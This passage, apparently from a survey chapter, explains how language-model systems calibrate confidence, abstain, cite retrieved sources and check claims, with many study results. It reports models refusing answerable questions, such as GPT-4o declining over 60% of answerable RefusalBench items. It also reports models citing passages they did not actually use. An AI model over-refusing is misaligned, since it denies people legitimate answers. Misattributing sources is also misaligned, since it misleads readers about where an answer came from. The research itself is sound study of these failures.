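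Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* with models that were given reference texts. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

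Even a change of settings between calibration and use can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on hard multiple-choice questions. The conformal method returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. When the settings were the same for calibration and use, the sets included the right option 90.2% of the time. They then kept the questions and trained models the same but calibrated under different settings, varying the numerical precision of the model's weights and the temperature, which controls how strongly its probabilities favour the top option. The average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

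An operator might well lower the model's numerical precision to save memory without thinking to repeat the calibration. The damage is hard to predict, because the same kind of mismatch did little harm for some models and datasets. One remedy is to calibrate under every setting the system might use and apply the most cautious cut-off. This preserves the guarantee under those settings, but makes the sets of options larger and so less useful.

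### Guaranteeing how often the system answers

Claim filtering helps little with a short answer, because removing the only claim leaves nothing. Xu and colleagues instead use conformal prediction to decide whether to answer or abstain, and they offer two guarantees.

The first concerns participation, or how often the system answers. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 50%, the cut-off is the 50th lowest uncertainty score. By the same ranking argument, the probability that the system answers a new question should be at least 50% and less than 51%.

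The second guarantee sets a minimum for the chance that a released answer is right:

chance of being right ≥ (k / m) × accuracy

In this formula, k is the guaranteed share of right answers that pass the cut-off, m is the upper limit on participation, and accuracy is the share of all calibration answers that are right. Suppose 60 of the 99 calibration answers are right and 45 of those 60 pass. The method sets k at 45/61, or about 0.738, slightly below the observed share of 45/60. The minimum is then (0.738 / 0.51) × (60/99), or about 88%. If the signal were useless, only about 30 of the 60 right answers would pass, and the minimum would be about 58%, close to the model's ordinary accuracy.

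The developer can choose how often the system answers, but how often those answers are right depends on the signal and the model. The second guarantee also treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With only 99 questions, that accuracy is a rough estimate, so the 88% is less certain than the participation rate. In tests on six datasets, the geometry signal gave the best results, with 75% of released answers right on average.

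### Changing the answer instead of withholding it

A system can also make a doubtful answer less specific instead of withholding it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) give the example of a model that most often answers "Los Angeles" when asked for the largest city in the United States. Their system samples many answers and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and gradually adds the most similar ones, such as New York. A language model then writes a statement that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none outside it. For Los Angeles and New York, this could be "a coastal city", which is true of the correct answer, New York.

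Labelled questions determine what share of the sampled answers the set must include. The developer chooses a maximum error rate and how certain to be of staying below it, and a statistical test finds the settings that meet both requirements. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The grading did not penalise vague answers, which are easier to get right, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the model contained more knowledge. The usefulness of a vague answer such as "a coastal city" depends on why the reader asked.

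Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, change how an answer is hedged without changing how specific it is. Their system retrieves hedging phrases rather than facts. They first built a list of phrases and had language models rate how much confidence each one conveys. For each new answer, the system estimates confidence, corrects the estimate with Platt scaling, and looks up the five phrases that best match the corrected estimate. A language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases.

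Models told to hedge use "probably" and "possibly" almost interchangeably. Yeh and colleagues address this by matching the hedge to a confidence score. The best confidence signal was agreement among 20 sampled answers. With it, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59% when the labelled examples came from the same dataset, and by 30% to 62% when they came from a different one. The method also did better than prompting models to hedge. Three small language models stood in for readers in these tests, so the effect on people is less certain. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be no better than the confidence signal, since a right and a wrong answer with the same score get the same hedge.

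### Adding a gate to an instruction

Developers can use a prompt and an outside check together. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that can block the answer. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers, stability when the question is rephrased, and the share of the answer's content words that appear in any text supplied with the question. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

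The main test had only 50 items, ten of each of five types: answerable questions, missing evidence, irrelevant evidence, conflicting evidence, and pressure to answer despite inadequate evidence. Hintsanen counts any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, whatever the answer's tone. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all items.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
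|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that getting hallucinations close to zero required both mechanisms, but the table doesn't support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The instruction alone removed every hallucination, so the gate had nothing to fix. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate made a difference of one item out of 50. The gate did better on the ten answerable items, blocking none of them, while the instruction made the two newer models decline one.

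A second test used 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time with the instruction alone. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions with the instruction, but on all 100 with the gate. This suggests that a gate can help when a model follows instructions poorly. However, the test had no answerable questions, so a program that blocked everything would also have scored 100%. The gate's design made it nearly certain to block everything in this test, because the score for supporting text was always zero. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The full system needs about 22 model calls per question.

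The gate did worst on conflicting evidence, where it let through seven of ten answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models picked one of the two sources and repeated its claim consistently, so the answers looked well supported.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on larger question sets, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Many wrong answers had a semantic entropy near zero, as did many right ones, and no cut-off can separate answers with the same score. On biomedical questions, entropy could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% unless the system declined nearly everything. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the cut-off to a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above it. Adding a probe brought the error rate much closer to the target, because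 the probe often gave different scores to answers that entropy could not separate.

An outside check can therefore guarantee that the same score always leads to the same decision, which no prompt in the earlier experiments achieved, but it can't ensure that the score reliably indicates whether an answer is right. If a system still releases too many wrong answers, a more reliable score is likely to help the developer more than a more elaborate rule. When the model is consistently wrong, that score may have to be based on evidence from outside the model.

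## How does retrieval-augmented generation tie a claim to a source?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds outside evidence, which is missing from checks on a model's own behaviour. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

A retrieval-augmented model can tie a claim to a source by citing a retrieved passage, which lets a reader or a program check whether the passage supports the claim. Retrieval alone doesn't make this connection. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that earlier retrieval-augmented models did not cite the passages they retrieved and were not guaranteed to follow them.

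### From a question to a cited answer

A retrieval system has to prepare its documents before anyone asks it a question such as "When did the US break away from England?", which comes from Gao and colleagues' benchmark. Gao and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Short passages are easier for a person to check than whole web pages, and more of them fit into a model's input. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also put the page's title at the top of each passage, which helps show what a phrase like "the treaty" refers to when the passage doesn't name it.

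The system then builds an index to search the passages quickly. A word-based index such as BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. An embedding index uses a neural network to turn every passage, and later the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can find a passage about "independence from Great Britain" even when the question says "break away from England". Embedding is part of the most common setup, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*.

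A search through millions of passages has to be fast, so it ranks them only roughly. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question more closely with the best candidates. In Wallat and colleagues' system, BM25 retrieved 30 passages, a reranker called ColBERT v2 reordered them, and the top five went into the prompt.

The prompt also contains the question and instructions for citing. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, instructed their models to use only the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The benchmark's sample answer to the question about independence gives July 2, 1776, as the date of the declaration, citing passages 1 and 2, and September 3, 1783, as the date of the Treaty of Paris, citing passage 3.

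In systems like these, the model generates the passage number token by token, like the rest of the answer, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that the numbered passage supports the sentence. The model also can't cite a passage that never reached the prompt. On the set of ambiguous questions that includes the one about independence, the five best passages contained only 56.8% of the answers Gao and colleagues were looking for.

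Current assistants often search more than once. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses prompts that imitate a commercial search product. Under these prompts, the model must search before it answers, may search up to three times per turn, and should try better queries if the results are insufficient. If the sources are relevant but imperfect, it should answer with caveats instead of continuing to search. Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search, read the results and look for gaps many times before writing a report of several pages, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

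### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

An automatic check splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the passages cited for it. Each claim must make sense on its own, so the check may have to replace "they signed it in 1783" with the names of the countries and the treaty. Gao and colleagues treat every sentence as one claim, while many later systems split sentences into single facts.

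Comparing a claim with its source passage is a task called natural language inference. A model receives both and outputs 1 if the passage implies the claim, or 0 if it does not. This tests only whether the passage supports the claim, so a false claim passes if the passage contains the same error.

Gao and colleagues turn these verdicts into two scores:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their cited passages / all claims

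citation precision = citations that help to support their claim / all citations

For recall, the checker joins all the passages cited for a claim and tests whether together they fully support it. A claim without a citation scores 0. For precision, a citation counts only if the claim passes that test and the cited passage either supports the claim alone or is necessary because the other passages would not fully support the claim without it.

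Suppose passage 1 gives the date of the declaration, passage 2 describes colonial trade, and passage 3 says that Britain recognised American independence in a treaty signed on September 3, 1783. An answer with four claims and five citations might score as follows.

| Claim | Passages cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress declared independence on July 2, 1776. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 of 2, because passage 2 adds nothing |
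| Britain recognised it about seven years later. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 2 of 2, because the gap depends on both dates |
| The treaty took effect in May 1784. | 3 | No | 0 of 1 |
| The last British troops left New York in November 1783. | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 2/4 (50%), and citation precision is 3/5 (60%). The last two claims are true, but a reader could not confirm them from the cited passages.

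Neither score is reliable on its own. Removing the bad citation from the answer's third claim would raise precision to 75% without letting the reader verify anything more. A system could also score nearly perfectly on both measures by copying the top passage and citing it, but this would often fail to answer the question. Gao and colleagues therefore also score the answer's correctness and fluency.

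The checker makes mistakes too. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on a system for legal answers, compares its checker with two law-trained annotators who labelled 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. About 80% of the claims the checker flagged needed attention, and it flagged 87.5% of all the claims in the sample that needed it. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, which overrepresents the rarer ones, so the checker probably catches a smaller share of the problems in ordinary use. The checker also can't test claims that the splitting step left out.

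### Citing while writing or finding a source afterwards

The model can cite passages as it writes, or the system can look for a supporting passage once the answer is complete. Gao and colleagues compared several methods using the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The second column shows the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

| Method | Expected answers given | Citation recall | Citation precision |
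|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing, with five passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| The same, keeping the best of four attempts | 40.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Search again during writing | 32.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Answer from memory, then find a source | 38.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Answers the model wrote from memory were nearly as accurate as those it wrote from passages, but their citations were far worse. For each sentence written from memory, the system cited the closest match among 100 retrieved passages, whether or not any of them supported it. Generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest citation recall improved the citations considerably. Some of the gain comes from selecting answers by citation recall, but human judges also found the citations better.

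ChatGPT was much weaker than current models, and the poor result for searching during writing may not hold for assistants since trained to search. The weakness of adding sources later seems more lasting, because a passage found afterwards can't have shaped the answer. A good match then depends on the model having been right and the search having found a passage that supports the answer.

Some products point to the exact words meant to support a claim. According to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Citations API returns references that locate the supporting text in a document down to the character. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, put the cited text in the link itself. These pointers save readers from searching a long page and make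 bad citations easier to notice, but the quoted words may still not imply the claim.

### Supporting a claim and being used for it

A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state this, and then cite whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the passage says that Berlin is the capital, it supports the claim even though the model didn't use it. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

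Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, for post-rationalization, which means citing a passage that the model didn't use to produce its answer. They took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. The phrase adds no evidence, so a model that cites the passage it used should have no reason to cite the altered one.

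In the answers where the original phrase reappeared, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. Their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes too far, because the test measures how often a planted phrase leads the model to cite a passage, not how many ordinary citations point to unused passages.

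Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a comparison without any planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

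When researchers planted words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the model almost never cited those passages for the same claims, so the planting caused the change.

The comparison matters more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked them for being cited. After planting, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like severe post-rationalization without that baseline. Wallat and colleagues ran no such comparison and counted only answers that repeated the original phrase, so their higher rates are hard to compare with these.

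Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse, though the study could not have detected a change smaller than about seven percentage points. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model no incentive to cite the passage it used or to state its confidence honestly.

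Even when a citation moves, the model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence, since the model could have answered from memory and picked a fitting source both times. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show which process occurred, so it alters activity inside a model to find which components affect its citations.

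If a cited source supports the claim, a reader who opens it doesn't need to know whether the model used that source or answered from memory. The difference matters to a reader who doesn't open the source and assumes from the citation that the answer came from a document, because an answer from memory carries all the risks of an answer given without retrieval.

### How often citations fail in practice

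A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or doesn't suit the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a commentary on AI and health information, distinguishes these problems and notes that a displayed citation often settles only whether the source exists. Retrieval has made invented sources much rarer. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from a clinical search tool and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims.

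SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical answers, tests whether the cited sources support the statements in an answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, and *Nature Communications* published a version in 2025 as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The figures here come from the 2024 version. Wu and colleagues collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five models answered all 1,200 questions, citing sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer.

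The models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent links, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The scoring was lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it. To check the scoring, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgments of the same pairs matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

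Some vendors of legal research tools said that retrieval avoids hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered Stanford study published in final form in 2025, tested such promises. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, by the study's definition. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising suggested.

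Both audits used systems that are now old. Xu and colleagues studied a recent one, Google's AI Overviews. They sent Google 55,393 trending search queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model split these into claims and compared 98,020 of the claims with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
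| Supported only in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. One contradicted claim in an Overview was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it. The vaguely supported claims might also fail a strict test of implication, which would raise the failure rate to about 15%.

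The true rate could also be lower. The auditors did not download pages from social media and video sites, and many of the rejected claims came from Overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also distort the results, because forecasts changed between when Google wrote the summary and when the auditors saved the page. The checking seems sound, since human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, but the splitting step missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of Overviews.

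An average Overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of failing, about 22% of Overviews would have had no failures. The actual share was 42%, so the failures cluster in certain answers. More credible sources did not support the claims noticeably better, which suggests that choosing good pages and reporting them accurately are separate problems.

Citations appear to be less reliable in long research reports. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. In a further test, the share of supported claims fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for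 GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload.

Their scoring probably makes the results look worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it counts an uncertain verdict as a failure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was much higher, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Audits repeatedly find a gap between working links and supported claims, but its size depends heavily on the task and the scoring rule.

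### Do readers open the citations?

Readers could catch many of these failures by opening the sources. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some said they checked an assistant's references and felt reassured by them.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even though they were judging accuracy, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. They looked at ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on 12%. Their satisfaction ratings mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, including for some systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to give precise rates, and people may check references even less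 in ordinary use.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a larger experiment with 303 people. Participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some of those with citations got links from a web search on the answer, while others got links that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

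Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random. They trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links, so at least some people noticed the difference. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least once. Hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as a check.

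People had less trust in the answers they checked, and when they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people may check the answers they already doubt. The relevant links came from a search made after the chatbot had answered, and nobody verified that they supported the answer. People therefore gave the extra trust because the answers looked sourced.

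Checking every cited source would take a lot of work. In an audit of 2,848 responses, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 different sources per response and Gemini 7.3. People also seem to visit fewer pages when they are given a generated summary. A randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

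A citation makes most readers trust a claim more, much as a high stated confidence does. If the source doesn't support the claim, the citation misleads them in the same way as "95% sure" attached to a guess. Because readers leave most citations unopened, the system has to catch the mismatch before it shows the answer.

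## How does a retrieval system decide to withhold a claim?

A retrieval system can withhold information at two points. Before the model writes, the system can judge whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. After the model drafts an answer, the system can compare each claim with the text and remove any that the text does not support.

Suppose a system searches for the station that first showed *To Serve and Protect* and finds a page about the series that doesn't name the station. The system should search again or abstain before the model writes anything. If the page does name the station, the model may still add a premiere date that isn't on the page, and the system can catch that only by checking the draft.

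### When the retrieved text is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it to live questions.

A text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory housed the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A text explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

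The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to guess missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Text that contradicts itself usually counts as insufficient too.

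Joren and colleagues had a language model apply this definition. On 115 deliberately difficult cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels 93% of the time after seeing one worked example. With so few cases, the true rate could be about five percentage points higher or lower. Searching the text for the known right answer agreed with the labels 81% of the time, but a live system can't use this method because it doesn't have the answer.

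They then used the automatic labels to study how models from 2024 answered. Gemini, GPT and Claude models usually did well with sufficient text, but with insufficient text they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. Part of that increase may be because searches are more likely to return insufficient text for hard questions.

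Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model supplied a missing link from memory. For example, one text listed the actresses in a film but not their earlier television roles, and a model that remembered the roles could work out the answer. A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

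Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's own confidence in a formula fitted to labelled answers:

chance of a wrong answer = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)

Here "sufficient" is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it is not, and σ converts the sum into a probability. With illustrative weights of a = 1.5, b = −2 and c = −1.5, an answer given with 70% confidence has a 20% chance of being wrong if the text is sufficient and a 52% chance if it is not. A system that withholds answers with more than a 40% chance of being wrong would release the first answer and withhold the second, although the model was equally confident in both.

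At the strictest settings on HotpotQA, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% compared with confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On a harder set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the label did not improve accuracy.

Training the model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B after replacing the answers to a fifth of the training questions with "I don't know", choosing only questions with insufficient text. On the harder set, right answers rose from 20% to 25%, but wrong answers also rose, from 27% to 36%, and abstentions fell from 54% to 39%. Most of the training examples still contained answers, which probably encouraged the model to answer more often.

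### Newer tests of sufficiency

A model may notice off-topic text easily but find it much harder to notice that one fact is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested the harder case with matched pairs. For the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", one passage names the director and another gives his year of birth. Replacing the second passage with one about the film's awards leaves two relevant passages that no longer answer the question.

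Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient text, and they refused up to 30% of those with sufficient text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found that three small models answered only 3% of questions at most when the passages lacked the answer. Setiawan removed all the passages that held the answer, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' questions kept part of the evidence. Setiawan also made the models fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped.

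Larger models judge sufficiency better, but still imperfectly. Chen and colleagues gave Joren and colleagues' prompt to GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, and measured how often it rated the sufficient text in a pair above the insufficient one. It scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance. The pairs contained near misses, and GPT-6 Luna gave both texts the same yes-or-no label in 26% to 57% of pairs, with each tie earning half a point. Its score therefore doesn't show that it did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 93%.

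Chen and colleagues' own scorer reached 0.837 with three small components, which check whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages are sufficient when read together. Used as a gate in front of the twelve models, the scorer lowered the share of insufficient cases they answered from 64% to 51%, but it also lowered the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86% to 78%.

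### Refusing for the right reason

Missing information is only one reason to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models answered correctly and used language models to alter the question or its documents in one of 176 ways. The alterations introduce six kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment |
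| Contradiction | The documents give revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The documents do not name the chief executive |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the documents give two salaries |
| Not a factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the documents give only their sizes |

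Each defect can be mild, medium or severe. A mild defect leaves the question answerable, so the model should refuse only when the defect is medium or severe. Muhamed and colleagues kept an altered question only if every model that checked it approved. This left 1,600 questions with a single document and 1,506 with several.

The evaluation covered more than 30 model variants from 2025 and earlier. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. On single documents, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 73.0% of its refusals correct. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Some of these failures were refusals for the wrong reason, which would still have kept a wrong answer from the reader.

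The models also refused too much. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused on single documents, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. It probably refuses ordinary questions less often, because the answerable ones in this test contained mild defects. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

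### Searching again

When the retrieved text is inadequate, a system can search for better text before withholding a claim. Self-RAG, introduced in 2023, trained a single model to decide when to do this as it writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the special markers the model produces, which indicate whether to retrieve more passages, whether a passage is relevant, whether a statement follows from it, and whether the whole response is useful.

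Corrective RAG, from 2024, leaves the decision to a separate evaluator that scores each document from −1 to 1. As *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, the system then takes one of three actions:

- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the documents and strips out irrelevant parts.
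- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise it combines the stripped documents with web results.

On one question set, Corrective RAG's thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so it discarded all the documents only when its evaluator rated every one almost certainly useless. The evaluator scores each document's relevance separately, so it can miss information that is lacking from the documents as a whole. On Chen and colleagues' matched pairs, Corrective RAG's evaluator scored 0.632 and Self-RAG's scored 0.746, both below GPT-6 Luna.

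A system for staff at a scientific facility applies the same idea with a newer model, GPT-5.4. According to *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), it scores a draft answer, and if less than half of the retrieved evidence counts as supported, it broadens the query and searches again, for up to two more rounds. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) adds an explicit stopping rule. If key parts of the question remain unsupported after the last round, the model has to state that the evidence can't answer it.

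Letting a model search more can make it less likely to abstain when it should. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, 300 of which were unanswerable because they concerned features added after the cut-off date of the searchable documents. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 40 configurations. Compared with no search, a single search raised the rate of honest abstention on the unanswerable questions in 38 of the 40. But when the models could judge the passages themselves and request up to two more rounds, the rate fell below its single-search level in 30 of the 40. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

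Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less, which seems to contradict the result for a single search, but they counted abstentions on all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable. Thakur and colleagues counted only abstentions on unanswerable questions. The drop in abstentions after further searching is more worrying. Each round probably adds passages close to the subject, which give the model more material for a plausible wrong answer. A system that searches repeatedly should therefore use something other than the answering model's judgement to decide when to stop.

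### Checking a draft claim by claim

A model can make claims that its documents don't support, even when they contain enough information to answer the question. To catch these claims, the system can run a support checker, like the one used to test citations, which scores how well the documents support each claim in the draft, from 0 to 1. The system then removes claims that score below a cut-off.

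Suppose someone asks how to take a blood-pressure medicine, and the system retrieves the medicine's leaflet. The medicine and the scores in this example are invented.

| Claim in the draft | Matching text in the leaflet | Support score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine lowers blood pressure. | The same statement | 0.98 | Keep | Keep |
| The usual dose is 10 mg once a day. | The same dose | 0.96 | Keep | Keep |
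| People with kidney disease need a lower dose. | "Reduce the dose in renal impairment" | 0.74 | Keep | Remove |
| You can take it with or without food. | "Food does not affect absorption" | 0.62 | Keep | Remove |
| It has been on sale since 2011. | None | 0.08 | Remove | Remove |

A cut-off of 0.5 removes only the claim that has no basis in the leaflet. A cut-off of 0.9 also removes the claims about kidney disease and food, because they paraphrase the leaflet and the checker gives them lower scores. The answer now reads: "The medicine lowers blood pressure. The usual dose is 10 mg once a day."

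The leaflet supports both of these sentences, but a reader with kidney disease would take them as advice to use the full dose. Deleting the qualification made the answer more dangerous, even though it raised the average support score. The conformal filters described earlier carry the same risk, since their guarantee covers false claims but not omitted ones.

A safer system would keep or remove the dose and its exception together. It could also replace a doubtful paraphrase with the leaflet's own words, or have the model rewrite the shortened answer and check it again as a whole. All of these take more work than deleting a sentence, but a stricter cut-off can't solve the problem.

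### How often support checkers are wrong

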